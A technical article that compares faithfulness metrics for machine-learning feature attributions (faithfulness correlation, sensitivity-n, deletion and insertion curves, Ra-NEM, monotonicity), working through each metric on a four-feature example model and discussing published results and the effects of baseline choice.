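# Faithfulness metrics for feature attributions: ROAR, infidelity, monotonicity and Shapley correlation

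## Feature attributions, feature removal and the worked example

A feature attribution is a list of numbers showing how much each input of a machine-learning model contributed to a particular prediction. An explainer is a method that computes feature attributions. A bank might use one to find out why its model refused an applicant. Researchers have proposed dozens of explainers, which often produce different attributions for the same prediction, so researchers have also proposed metrics for comparing explainers. Most of these metrics are meant to measure faithfulness, which is how accurately an attribution reflects what the model does.

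A model is a function $f$ that takes a vector of features $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ and returns a number $f(x)$, its prediction. The number might be a house price or, in a classification problem, the score of one class. An explainer takes both $f$ and $x$ and returns a vector with $d$ entries. A positive entry usually means that the feature pushed the output up and a negative one that it pushed the output down, although some explainers return only non-negative entries, as Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) note in *What Makes a Good Explanation?* Most explainers also take a reference input $x'$, such as all zeros or the average of the data, and divide the difference $f(x) - f(x')$ among the features. The choice of reference involves assumptions, and Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude in their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that no attribution method is free of them.

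### The explainers

Nine explainers recur in the published comparisons. The simplest is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each feature moves slightly away from its value in $x$. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the straight line from $x'$ to $x$ and multiplies each feature's average by the distance that feature has moved:

$$IG_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

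SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many copies of $x$, each with random noise added. All of these methods need a model with usable gradients, so they can't be applied to ensembles of decision trees. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) make this point about integrated gradients in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*.

The remaining explainers only need to be able to run the model on arbitrary inputs. LIME generates variations on $x$, gives more weight to those close to it, and fits a simple linear model to the outputs; the coefficients are the attribution. MAPLE also fits a linear model around $x$, but uses an ensemble of trees to determine which training examples count as near. SHAP estimates Shapley values from cooperative game theory, which credit each feature with its average contribution over all the orders in which the features could be added. *Explaining individual predictions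 when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) introduced SHAPR, a version of SHAP for dependent features. L2X trains a second model to select the few features most informative about the output. *Explanations of model predictions with live and breakDown packages* (Staniak and Biecek, 2018) describes breakDown, which puts the features in a single order chosen step by step and credits each with the change in output at its step.

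Explainers give different attributions partly because they explain different quantities. Aas and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a driver's probability of crashing. The Shapley values add up to the difference between this driver's probability and the average over all licensed drivers, while the LIME values add up to the difference from an average over similar drivers. A feature that the driver shares with all similar drivers could therefore matter a great deal in the first comparison and hardly at all in the second.

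### Faithfulness and plausibility

Feature attributions are harder to grade than a classifier's predictions, which can be compared with the labels on the test images. Explainers are needed because, for a trained network with many interacting features, there is generally no independent record of how much each feature mattered.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues against testing faithfulness by asking people whether an explanation looks right. That measures plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to humans. The paper holds that people cannot judge faithfulness, since anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. It also rejects better performance by users as evidence of faithfulness. Suppose an explainer highlights random content words when a text model is correct and random punctuation marks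 when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking explanations and make better decisions, even though the highlights were unrelated to how the model reached its output. The danger is greatest where an explanation carries legal weight. A judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, may be worse off than with no explanation.

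The remaining option is to test attributions against the model itself, but these tests are indirect. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, describes faithfulness as an open validation problem because each test is a proxy with its own assumptions, and because conclusions vary across tasks and models. Subhash and colleagues also found papers that use the same term for different quantities and different terms for the same quantity, often using "fidelity" to mean faithfulness.

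Jacovi and Goldberg also note, without endorsing the assumption, that any explanation that scores parts of an input assumes the parts contribute independently of each other. Where this assumption fails, a single number per feature cannot describe everything the model does, so we have to decide which part of the model's behaviour the number should describe.

### Two kinds of correlation

The last step in many of the metrics is to compute a correlation between two lists of numbers. The Pearson correlation measures how closely the two lists follow a straight line when plotted against each other. It is 1 for a perfect rising line, −1 for a perfect falling one, and 0 when there is no linear trend. The Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of the ranks, so it depends only on the order of the numbers. For the lists (1, 2, 3, 4) and (1, 2, 3, 100), the Spearman correlation is 1 because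 the order is the same, while the Pearson correlation is about 0.79.

Neither depends on overall scale, so an explainer whose attributions are all ten times too large gets the same correlation as one whose attributions are the right size.

Spearman correlation also shows roughly how much explainers disagree in practice. Sarpong and Commey report that Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between two explanations of the same prediction.

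### Ways of removing a feature

Both the explainers and the metrics rely heavily on removing a feature and observing what happens to the output. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows that 26 existing methods, including SHAP and LIME, can each be defined by how they remove features, which aspect of the model's behaviour they observe, and how they summarise the results. Most models cannot run with an input missing, so the removed feature has to be replaced with something.

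Suppose a model $f$ predicts income from age and years of work experience, and we want to remove experience from the record of a 20-year-old. The simplest method is to replace it with a baseline, a fixed value that stands for absence, such as zero or the mean. If $S$ is the set of features kept and $\bar S$ the set removed, the output becomes $f(x_S, x'_{\bar S})$, where $x'$ is the baseline. For images, the baseline is often grey or black pixels.

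The alternative is to average over many values. The conditional expectation,

$$E[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S],$$

averages the output over the values that are likely given the features that remain, in this case the experience that 20-year-olds actually have. The interventional expectation,

$$E[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})],$$

averages over the experience of everybody in the data, whatever their age. It therefore runs the model on 20-year-olds with thirty years of work behind them, which is an off-distribution input, unlike anything in the training data. (Many papers call the conditional expectation "observational" and the interventional one "marginal".) The two coincide when the features are independent and in general differ otherwise.

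Other options include blurring part of an image or training a separate model for every subset of features. Covert and colleagues argue that blurring leaves large objects such as mountains in place, and that LIME's procedure for tabular data does not fully remove a feature because the replacement value depends on the original one.

Researchers disagree about which expectation is correct. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue for the interventional expectation using two coins that always land the same way and a model that returns the first coin and ignores the second. When both coins show 1, the output is 1/2 above its average. Shapley values based on the conditional expectation split this difference equally, so the ignored coin gets 1/4. With the interventional expectation, it gets 0. Janzing and colleagues conclude that the conditional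 expectation is the wrong way to define dropping a feature. Aas and colleagues instead treat the conditional expectation as correct. The common implementation, Kernel SHAP, treats features as independent, which they regard as an error that can produce very wrong explanations even of a linear model.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, propose that each side is right for a different purpose. An attribution based on the interventional expectation is "true to the model" because it credits only features the model uses. One based on the conditional expectation is "true to the data" because it spreads credit among correlated features, including ones the model ignores. Their example of when to be true to the model is a rejected loan applicant who wants to know what to change. They trained a logistic regression on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer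 lender, ranked each applicant's features by each kind of Shapley value, and replaced up to ten of them with their means in ranked order. The predicted odds of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This was nearly guaranteed, because in a linear model a feature's interventional Shapley value equals the amount by which the output falls when that feature is set to its mean.

Their second example is from biology, where the model is used only to find out which genes matter. Using gene-expression data from leukaemia patients, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 genes out of 1,000 and fitted a sparse linear model. Ranking genes by the conditional version recovered more of the 40. A sparse model tends to keep one gene from a correlated group, and the conditional expectation gives some credit to the others.

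Faithfulness concerns the model, so the loan example is more relevant, and Chen and colleagues recommend the interventional choice for most explanations of models. But that choice evaluates the model on off-distribution inputs, which is a serious drawback, and Covert and colleagues argue that only the conditional expectation is consistent with the axioms of probability. The conditional expectation, however, is hard to use in practice. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) still assumes that the conditional distribution is typically unknown and needs approximating. A crude approximation can fail badly. Sundararajan and Najmi show that averaging over the training rows that match $x$ exactly gives all features equal Shapley values, regardless of the model, if every value in $x$ is unique in the data.

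Computing a metric involves the same choice, so Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021) implement both expectations in *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*. A metric that removes features in one way is likely to favour explainers that remove them the same way.

### A model with four features

A small example makes these differences concrete. The model is

$$f(x) = 3x_1 + 4\max(x_2, x_3) + x_4,$$

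and the prediction to explain is the one at $x = (1, 1, 1, 1)$, where the output is 8. The baseline is all zeros, where the output is 0. In the data, $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_4$ are independent fair coins with values 0 and 1, and $x_3$ always equals $x_2$.

A second model,

$$g(x) = 3x_1 + 4x_2 + x_4,$$

does not use $x_3$ at all. Since $x_2$ and $x_3$ are always equal in the data, $f$ and $g$ give the same output on every row. They differ only on inputs that never occur. At $(1, 0, 1, 1)$, for instance, $f$ returns 8 and $g$ returns 4.

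The two expectations differ on $g$. With every feature removed, the average output of $g$ is 4. Restoring only $x_3 = 1$ leaves the interventional expectation at 4, because $g$ ignores $x_3$, but raises the conditional expectation to 6, because $x_3 = 1$ implies $x_2 = 1$. The conditional expectation is also 6 for $f$. It uses only rows that occur in the data, so an explainer that relies on it alone cannot distinguish $f$ from $g$.

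There are three candidate attributions for $f$:

| Attribution | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | $x_4$ | Sum | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | removing one feature at a time |
| B | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 8 | exact Shapley values |
| C | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 8 | adding features in the order $x_2, x_1, x_4, x_3$ |

Attribution A sets each feature to zero in turn, keeps the others at 1, and gives the feature a score equal to the drop in output. Without $x_1$ the output drops from 8 to 5, so $x_1$ gets 3. Without $x_4$ it drops from 8 to 7, so $x_4$ gets 1. Setting either $x_2$ or $x_3$ to zero doesn't change the output, because the other is still 1 and so is their maximum. Both therefore get 0.

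Attribution C works in the opposite direction, starting with all zeros and an output of 0. Adding $x_2$ raises the output to 4, adding $x_1$ raises it to 7, and adding $x_4$ raises it to 8. Adding $x_3$ last changes nothing. breakDown's greedy rule would choose this order with a zero baseline, since at each step it adds the feature that moves the output furthest from its starting point. The only tie is between $x_2$ and $x_3$ at the first step, and choosing $x_3$ would have given $(3, 0, 4, 1)$. *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations* (2019) points out more generally that order affects the explanation whenever a model is not additive (not a sum of separate effects).

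Both attributions are defensible. Each number in A is a change in output that one can verify by running the model once, and someone who can alter only one feature should leave $x_2$ and $x_3$ alone. But A accounts for only 4 of the 8 points, and its two zeros don't show that removing $x_2$ and $x_3$ together lowers the output by 4. B accounts for all 8 points and treats $x_2$ and $x_3$ alike, as $f$ does. However, adding either of them to any set of features changes the output by 4 or 0, so B's value of 2 for each is an average that matches no single change.

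C also accounts for all 8 points, and it is exactly right for $g$. Because $g$ is additive, removing features one at a time or adding them in any order gives $(3, 4, 0, 1)$. Whether this supports C as an attribution for $f$ depends on when two models count as the same. Jacovi and Goldberg find that many tests of faithfulness assume that two models reason alike if and only if they make the same predictions. Under that assumption, a faithful explainer should give the same explanation for any two models whose predictions match. C would be acceptable for both $f$ and $g$ if only the data counted, since their predictions match there, but they differ on some of the 16 possible inputs, and an explainer that returned C for $f$ would have missed the role of $x_3$.

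## Faithfulness correlation and deletion curves

The most direct test of an attribution is to remove a feature, run the model again, and compare the change in output with the number the explainer gave that feature. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, turned this comparison into a score now known as faithfulness correlation. They removed each feature on its own, recorded how far the probability of the predicted class dropped, and correlated the drops with the attributions. If $a_i$ is the attribution of feature $i$, and $x_{-i}$ is the input with only feature $i$ replaced by its baseline, the score is the correlation between the two lists

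$$(a_1, \dots, a_d) \quad\text{and}\quad \big(f(x) - f(x_{-1}), \dots, f(x) - f(x_{-d})\big).$$

They did not specify which correlation coefficient they used. Later versions use Pearson's.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used the score to compare LIME and SHAP with a self-explaining neural network, a type of model they designed. The network multiplies each feature by a coefficient that depends on the input and sums the results, and the coefficients serve as the explanation. Setting a coefficient to zero removes the feature without a baseline, which they think makes the test more reliable. But it also lowers the sum by exactly the coefficient times the feature, so a test run this way largely checks the explanation against itself, which gives the network an advantage over LIME and SHAP.

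IBM's AI Explainability 360 toolkit (AIX360) implements faithfulness correlation for any classifier. The user supplies a baseline value for each feature. The code sets one feature at a time to its baseline, records the new probability of the originally predicted class, and returns the negative of the Pearson correlation between the attributions and these probabilities. This equals the correlation between the attributions and the drops in probability, because the starting probability is the same for every feature.

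Liu and colleagues use a different formula in XAI-Bench, their benchmark of explainers on synthetic data. With $F$ for the full set of features, it is

$$\text{Pearson}\Big(\big|E[f(X) \mid X_{F\setminus i} = x_{F\setminus i}] - f(x)\big|_{1 \le i \le d},\; [a_i]_{1 \le i \le d}\Big).$$

The conditional expectation replaces the baseline. The formula also takes the absolute value of each change in output but keeps the signs of the attributions, which penalises correct negative attributions. For example, the attribution $(3, -3, 1)$ perfectly describes the model $3x_1 - 3x_2 + x_3$ at the input $(1, 1, 1)$ with a baseline of zero. It has a correlation of 1 with the signed drops, but −0.19 with the absolute changes of 3, 3 and 1. Taking absolute values of the attributions as well would fix the problem.

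When features are correlated, using the conditional expectation can lower the faithfulness correlation of a correct attribution. In the four-feature example, $x_3$ always equals $x_2$ in the data, so removing $x_2$ alone never changes the conditional expectation, even for $g$, which depends heavily on $x_2$. Attribution C is exactly right for $g$, but its faithfulness correlation on $g$ is 1.00 with a zero baseline and only 0.26 with the conditional expectation.

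For $f$ itself, with a zero baseline, attribution A scores 1.00, B scores 0.58 and C scores 0.26. A gets a perfect score because its entries are the drops that the metric measures, so other explainers can at most match it.

B scores lower because it gives $x_2$ and $x_3$ a value of 2 each, although removing either one alone leaves the output unchanged. The same happens whenever a model has two sources for the same information, such as two neighbouring pixels or two words that both signal a positive review. Liu and colleagues recommend the metric for finding which single feature would change the output most, and suggest that it suits data with less correlated features.

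### Removing several features together

The obvious remedy is to remove features in groups. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) defines sensitivity-$n$. An attribution satisfies it if, for every set of $n$ features, the attributions in the set add up to the change in output from setting all $n$ to zero. When $n$ is the total number of features, the attributions must sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, which integrated gradients guarantees. When $n = 1$, each attribution must equal the drop from removing that feature alone. The explainer that produced A, which Ancona and colleagues call Occlusion-1, meets this requirement by construction.

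None of the explainers they studied can satisfy sensitivity-$n$ for every $n$ unless the model behaves linearly. In the example, sensitivity-1 requires attribution A, which fails sensitivity-2 because its values for $x_2$ and $x_3$ sum to 0, but removing both features lowers the output by 4.

Ancona and colleagues therefore measure how closely an attribution satisfies the property. For a random set $S$ of $n$ features, they sum the attributions in $S$ and measure the drop in output when all of $S$ is set to zero. They repeat this for 100 sets and take the Pearson correlation between the sums and the drops. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, define faithfulness in almost the same way, with a fixed subset size and a baseline chosen by the user. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) adapts the test to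 images by removing whole segments instead of scattered pixels.

On $f$ there are only six pairs and four triples of features, so we can compute these correlations exactly:

| Attribution | One feature removed | Two removed | Three removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.38 | −0.33 |
| B | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| C | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.26 |

A's score falls from perfect to negative as the subsets grow. With three features removed, the largest drop is 7, from removing $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$. A predicts a drop of only 3 for that set, but predicts 4 for two sets whose actual drop is 4.

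Ancona and colleagues found the same pattern in trained networks. They tested image classifiers on three datasets, including ImageNet, and text classifiers on film reviews, varying $n$ from one feature to about 80% of them and averaging across a thousand inputs from each dataset. Occlusion-1's correlation fell steadily as $n$ grew in every experiment but one. They recommend Occlusion-1 for identifying the few most important features, and integrated gradients or similar methods for effects that involve many features at once. The exception was a very shallow network for film reviews, where all the explainers had nearly perfect correlations at almost every $n$. They take this to mean that the network was close to linear, with each word contributing independently of the others. High scores for every explainer may therefore only show that the model was easy to explain.

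### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion curve also removes features in groups, but the attribution determines the groups. Starting from the full input, we remove features one at a time, from highest attribution to lowest, until none are left, and record the output at each step. If the ranking is good, the output should fall quickly, so a smaller area under the curve is better. *Evaluating the Visualization of What a Deep Neural Network Has Learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2017) used this procedure on image regions. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) paired it with an insertion curve, which starts from an image with everything removed and restores the highest-ranked pixels first. Here the output should rise quickly, so a larger area is better. The paper's explainer, also called RISE, hides random parts of the image and scores each pixel by the average output when that pixel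 is visible. Neither curve involves retraining the model.

Faithfulness correlation puts each feature back before removing the next, so it measures a feature's effect with all the others present. On a deletion curve, the effect of the third feature depends on the two already removed. The curves also use only the order of the attributions, so an explainer that returned $(300, 2, 2, 1)$ for $f$ would get the same curves as one that returned B.

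The table below gives the output of $f$ after each of the first three steps. It omits the fourth step, where every deletion curve reaches 0 and every insertion curve reaches 8. Swapping $x_2$ and $x_3$ where they tie does not change the values.

| Attribution | Order | Deletion outputs | Mean (lower is better) | Insertion outputs | Mean (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $x_1, x_4, x_2, x_3$ | 5, 4, 4 | 4.33 | 3, 4, 8 | 5.00 |
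| B | $x_1, x_2, x_3, x_4$ | 5, 5, 1 | 3.67 | 3, 7, 7 | 5.67 |
| C | $x_2, x_1, x_4, x_3$ | 8, 5, 4 | 5.67 | 4, 7, 8 | 6.33 |

B now leads on deletion, and no other ordering of the four features gives a lower mean. A does badly because it leaves $x_2$ and $x_3$ until last, although removing them together lowers the output more than removing either of the other two features. However, A is ahead after two removals, when the output is 4 with its order and 5 with B's. After three, the output is still 4 with A's order but 1 with B's. Ancona and colleagues saw a similar crossover on an image of a handwritten zero. Removing the pixels Occlusion-1 ranked highest changed the output faster at first, but integrated gradients was ahead after about 20 pixels.

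C comes last on deletion and first on insertion, where its mean is the highest possible. This is again because $x_2$ and $x_3$ are interchangeable. When we add features to an empty input, $x_3$ contributes nothing once $x_2$ is present, so it should be ranked last. When we remove features from a full input, the output falls only after both are removed, so they should be ranked next to each other. No single ranking can satisfy both requirements and be optimal on both curves.

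*Greedy PIG* (2023) reports a related result for integrated gradients, which gives a group of redundant features equal scores when the baseline is all zeros. If we switch one of them on in the baseline and rerun the method, the others get zero. The equal scores resemble B, and the scores from the second run reflect the logic of C. Whether a redundant feature matters depends on what is already present, and each metric is based on its own assumption about that.

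### How the baseline changes the ranking

Researchers use these curves most often on images, where the best baseline is far from obvious. With a black baseline, removing a pixel that is already black changes nothing, however much the pixel matters. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) tested how much the choice of baseline affects comparisons between explainers. They computed deletion and insertion scores for a ResNet50 image classifier trained on ImageNet, using 11 baselines and 14,000 explanations. The baselines included zero, the average colour of the dataset, random noise, shuffled pixels, and versions of the image with part of its frequency content scrambled.

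The deletion ranking of the explainers changed substantially with the baseline, so someone could often find a baseline that favoured a particular explainer. The insertion ranking was much more stable, but Picard and colleagues argue that this stability is misleading. They measured how unusual each altered image was by its distance from the nearest training example in the network's internal representation. About 80% of the insertion score came from images that were strongly off-distribution, because the curve starts with an image consisting entirely of baseline. An explainer can therefore score well with any baseline by restoring whichever pixels bring the image closer to the training data. Most of the deletion score came from images closer to the training data. On a vision transformer, deletion was as unstable as on the ResNet50, and insertion was less stable.

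The disagreement appears even in a linear model, which Picard and colleagues also analyse. Feature $i$ has weight $w_i$ and contributes $w_i x_i$ to the output. With a baseline of zero, removing the feature subtracts $w_i x_i$, so the best deletion order ranks features by this product, as integrated gradients and occlusion both do. If removal instead means adding random noise to the feature, the average change depends only on $w_i$, and the plain gradient gives the natural ranking. Suppose two features have weights 3 and 1 and values 1 and 10. Setting them to zero lowers the output by 3 and 10, while adding noise with an average of 0.5 changes it by 1.5 and 0.5 on average, so the two baselines rank the features in opposite orders.

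The proof for the noise case has the direction wrong. It uses noise between 0 and 1, which on average raises the output when the weight is positive. Removing the features with the largest weights first therefore maximises the deletion score instead of minimising it. The main point still holds, because the best order depends on the weights alone under noise and on the products under a zero baseline.

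A good baseline should remove the information in a pixel while keeping the image close to the training data. None of the 11 baselines did both well. Replacing pixels with a generative model's output keeps the image realistic but may leave the information in place. Picard and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. If an attribution correctly highlights the snow, the generative model replaces it with more snow, and the classifier's output hardly changes.

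Their alternative baseline is an image computed for each classifier to bring the signals entering its last layer as close to zero as possible. This gave a better trade-off between removing information and staying close to the training data. The ranking of explainers under this baseline may still not be correct, since there is no independent ranking to compare it with. They also tested a proposal by Blücher and colleagues to subtract the deletion score from the insertion score, and found that the combined ranking still depended on the baseline. Another way to deal with off-distribution inputs is to retrain the model on inputs with features removed, as in ROAR.

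Many claims made for new explainers rest on tests of this kind. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2025), in *CID*, for instance, call their explainer more faithful than established ones because it does better on comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Comprehensiveness is the fall in output after removing the top-ranked features, and sufficiency is the fall after removing everything else, so they correspond to points on a deletion curve and an insertion curve. Such a claim holds for the removal method used in the test, but may not hold for others.

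### Training an explainer on the curves

If faithfulness is defined by good curves, an explainer can be trained to produce them. In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) do this with Ra-NEM, a neural network that reads the internal representations of a fixed image classifier and outputs a score for every pixel. During training, Ra-NEM ranks an image's pixels and only the top $k$ are kept, with $k$ chosen at random. Zeros, a blurred copy of the image or random noise replace the rest. Ra-NEM receives a higher reward when the classifier still gives a high probability to its original prediction. Because $k$ varies, the ranking has to work at every cut-off. A small amount of randomness in the ranking and a smooth approximation to the cut-off allow training by gradient descent.

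Møller and colleagues trained Ra-NEM on 10,000 ImageNet images and tested it on 1,000 others, with four classifiers. The score was the area under the insertion curve, with a blurred baseline, minus the area under the deletion curve, with a zero baseline. Ra-NEM averaged 0.494, compared with 0.422 for RISE and 0.374 for integrated gradients. It came first on three of the four classifiers. On the fourth, the older VGG16, it came fifth with 0.395, while RISE scored 0.532. So training on the target doesn't guarantee the best score. They suggest this is because Ra-NEM predicts an attribution in one pass, whereas most of its competitors work directly with the classifier's output for each new image.

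Møller and colleagues also tested the effect of the baseline, using three explainers on one classifier, ConvNeXt. Ra-NEM came first with noise, zero and blur, although its lead over RISE shrank from 0.199 with zero to 0.063 with blur. They describe the ranking as apparently stable, but the order of RISE and integrated gradients depends on the choice of baselines. RISE scores higher whenever both curves use the same baseline, while integrated gradients scores higher (0.332 against 0.253) in their main results for ConvNeXt, which use blur for insertion and zero for deletion.

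The high scores still show that, on images it had not seen in training, Ra-NEM was more reliable than most of its competitors at finding small sets of pixels that preserved the classifier's prediction. It does not seem to have learned the quirks of one baseline, since a version trained only with noise scored 0.465 on ConvNeXt, almost the same as the 0.468 of the version trained with all three baselines. Ra-NEM also did well on a test that measures how much of the image must be set to zero before the predicted class changes. On ResNet50, this took 17% of the image for Ra-NEM and 24% for RISE.

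Once an explainer is trained on the insertion curve, its scores no longer provide independent evidence of faithfulness. We normally treat a good curve as a sign that an explainer has picked up what the model relies on, but that inference is reasonable only if the explainer had no other way to get a good curve, and training on the curve provides one. Møller and colleagues observe that Ra-NEM often highlights outlines, such as the edge of a hammer's head, and infer that the classifier doesn't need most of the hammerhead. This may be right, but it may also be that an outline against a blurred or blank background is an effective way to trigger the class, even if the classifier relies on something else when given the whole photograph. Both explanations are consistent with a high score, so the score can't distinguish between them.

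Ra-NEM's training objective is to keep the output high with only the top $k$ features present, for random $k$. For the four-feature model $f$, C's ordering and the same ordering with $x_2$ and $x_3$ swapped do this best. An explainer trained perfectly on this objective would therefore rank one of the two interchangeable features first and the other last. It would have the best possible insertion curve but the worst deletion curve of the three attributions.

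Møller and colleagues treat the insertion and deletion curves as equivalent when both use the same baseline, with the area under one equal to one minus the area under the other. This is true of the deletion curve in their formula, which removes the lowest-ranked pixels first, but not when the highest-ranked pixels are removed first, as in RISE, because the two curves then pass through different subsets. They also defend the objective by pointing out that any single attribution map assumes a consistent ordering, in which the best set of $k$ features always contains the best set of $k - 1$. This nesting holds for insertion on $f$ but fails for deletion, where the best single feature to remove is $x_1$, the best pairs are $x_1$ with $x_4$ or $x_2$ with $x_3$, and the best triple is $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$.

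Ra-NEM's output is also only a ranking. Møller and colleagues note that the size of its scores doesn't reflect how much the classifier's output would change, so it would be unfair to judge the scores by sensitivity-$n$ or by any metric that uses squared error in place of correlation. A user who wants to know whether one pixel matters twice as much as another would need a different explainer, and the curves wouldn't help them choose one.

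## Monotonicity and its three definitions

Deletion and insertion curves use only the order of an attribution's entries, and so do the metrics that share the name monotonicity. The common idea is that features with higher attributions should have larger effects on the output. Researchers have turned this idea into three metrics: a pass/fail test, a fraction of correctly ordered steps, and a rank correlation. They disagree about the three attributions for $f$:

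| Attribution | Pass/fail test | Ordered steps, as described | Ordered steps, as printed | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | pass | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1.00 |
| B | pass | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.33 |
| C | pass | 1 | 0 | 0.11 |

The fraction of ordered steps has two columns because the XAI-Bench paper describes it one way in words and the opposite way in its formula. C gets the best possible score under the description and the worst under the formula.

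Subhash and colleagues place metrics of this type under "relative change" in their survey of definitions. These metrics require an important feature to have a larger effect than an unimportant one, but unlike sensitivity-$n$, they don't require the attribution to equal the effect.

### The pass/fail test

*One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) describes the pass/fail test from IBM's AIX360 toolkit. The test starts with every feature at its baseline, restores the features with positive attributions one at a time, from the lowest attribution to the highest, and records the probability of the predicted class after each step. The probability should keep rising. The paper gives no formula for a score, but the natural reading is that an attribution passes if the probability never falls.

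On $f$, the output goes through 1 and 4 with attribution A, through 1, 5, 5 and 8 with B, and through 1, 4 and 8 with C. All three pass, though B would fail if the test required a rise at every step, because $x_3$ adds nothing once $x_2$ is present. Every other attribution would also pass, even an absurd one such as $(1, 50, 7, 100)$, because restoring a feature never lowers $f$, whatever the order.

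The same problem affects all additive models. If each feature changes the output by a fixed amount, the order in which we restore the features doesn't affect whether the output ever falls. The test then detects only one kind of error, a positive attribution for a feature that lowers the output. Order matters only when a feature can raise the output in one combination and lower it in another.

Features with negative attributions must be left out. Otherwise $(3, -3, 1)$, the correct attribution for $3x_1 - 3x_2 + x_3$, would fail, because restoring $x_2$ first would lower the output to −3. The pass/fail result is also coarse when there are many features, since one tiny dip in a hundred steps counts as much as a long decline.

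Arya and colleagues credit the metric to *Generating Contrastive Explanations with Monotonic Attribute Functions*, a paper by several of the same researchers (Luss, Chen and colleagues, 2020) that first circulated in 2019, but the measure in that paper is different. It restores image regions from the highest-ranked down, ranks the class scores after each step, and correlates these ranks with the ranks expected if the score kept rising. The result is graded, so a single dip in the class score lowers it only slightly. Luss and colleagues used it to compare LIME with their own explainer, CEM-MAF, which looks for a small set of regions sufficient to keep the predicted class. LIME's correlation was close to zero on photographs of faces, and CEM-MAF's was much higher, but both were nearly perfect on images of skin lesions.

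In their survey, Subhash and colleagues define AIX360's metric differently, as the correlation between the attributions and the outputs when only one feature is kept and all the others are at their baselines. In the toolkit's own description, each restored feature stays in place as the next is added. On $f$, the survey's formula gives the same scores as removing three features at a time (−0.33 for A, 0.58 for B and 0.26 for C), because keeping one of four features means removing the other three. The survey's definition therefore ranks B first, while the definition in the toolkit's paper shows no difference between the attributions.

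### The fraction of correctly ordered steps

XAI-Bench also restores features one at a time, but from the most important to the least, and it compares the sizes of successive effects. Let $S_i$ be the set of the $i$ most important features, with $S_0$ empty. The effect of the next feature is

$$\delta_i = E[f(X) \mid X_{S_{i+1}} = x_{S_{i+1}}] - E[f(X) \mid X_{S_i} = x_{S_i}].$$

Liu and colleagues describe the score in words as the fraction of steps at which a feature has a larger effect than the next one. However, their formula is

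$$\frac{1}{d-1}\sum_{i=0}^{d-2} \mathbb{1}\big[\,|\delta_i| \le |\delta_{i+1}|\,\big],$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. This counts the steps at which the effect grows. If no two neighbouring effects are equal, the two versions add up to 1, so the best explainer by one is the worst by the other.

With a zero baseline, the successive effects on $f$ are 3, 1, 4 and 0 in A's order; 3, 4, 0 and 1 in B's; and 4, 3, 1 and 0 in C's. The effects shrink at two of A's three steps, one of B's and all of C's. Using either the conditional or the interventional expectation instead halves every effect but leaves the scores unchanged.

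The description makes more sense than the formula, because the formula gives the lowest scores to attributions that put the largest effects first. Liu and colleagues also refer to decreasing effects when discussing their results. Alternatively, the formula may have been meant for features added from least to most important, as in AIX360. A and B would then both score 2/3 and C would score 1/3.

The paper does not establish whether the published scores came from the metric as described or from the printed formula, but they fit the description slightly better. On simulated data about forest fires, SHAP scored 0.591 and LIME 0.598, compared with 0.537 for random attributions, whereas the printed formula should usually put good explainers below random ones. This evidence is weak because, on a neural network with moderately correlated features, the explainers scored between 0.517 and 0.562, with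 breakDown highest, and random attributions scored 0.525. The same explainers' correlations with exact Shapley values ranged from −0.13 to 0.93. Comparing a new explainer with the published monotonicity scores requires checking which direction the benchmark's code uses.

The treatment of negative attributions could help explain why the scores are so close to random. The definition doesn't specify whether the "most important" features have the highest attributions or the largest absolute values. Suppose an additive model has effects of 5, 3, 1, −2, −4 and −6, and the attribution matches them exactly. Ranked from highest to lowest attribution, the features have effects of size 5, 3, 1, 2, 4 and 6. The sizes shrink at only two of the five steps, so a perfect attribution scores 0.4, or 0.6 with the printed formula. Ranking by absolute value would give 1, or 0 with the printed formula.

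The metric also compares only neighbouring features, so it poorly measures how wrong a ranking is. Suppose an additive model has four features with effects of 4, 3, 2 and 1. An attribution that puts the most important feature last but orders the others correctly gives effects of 3, 2, 1, 4 and scores 2/3 as described. An attribution that swaps the top two features with each other, and likewise the bottom two, gives 3, 4, 1, 2 and scores only 1/3. The Spearman correlation between the attribution and the effects is −0.2 for the first ranking and 0.6 for the second, which better reflects how serious the mistakes are. With four features, the fraction also has only four possible values, so many different rankings get the same score.

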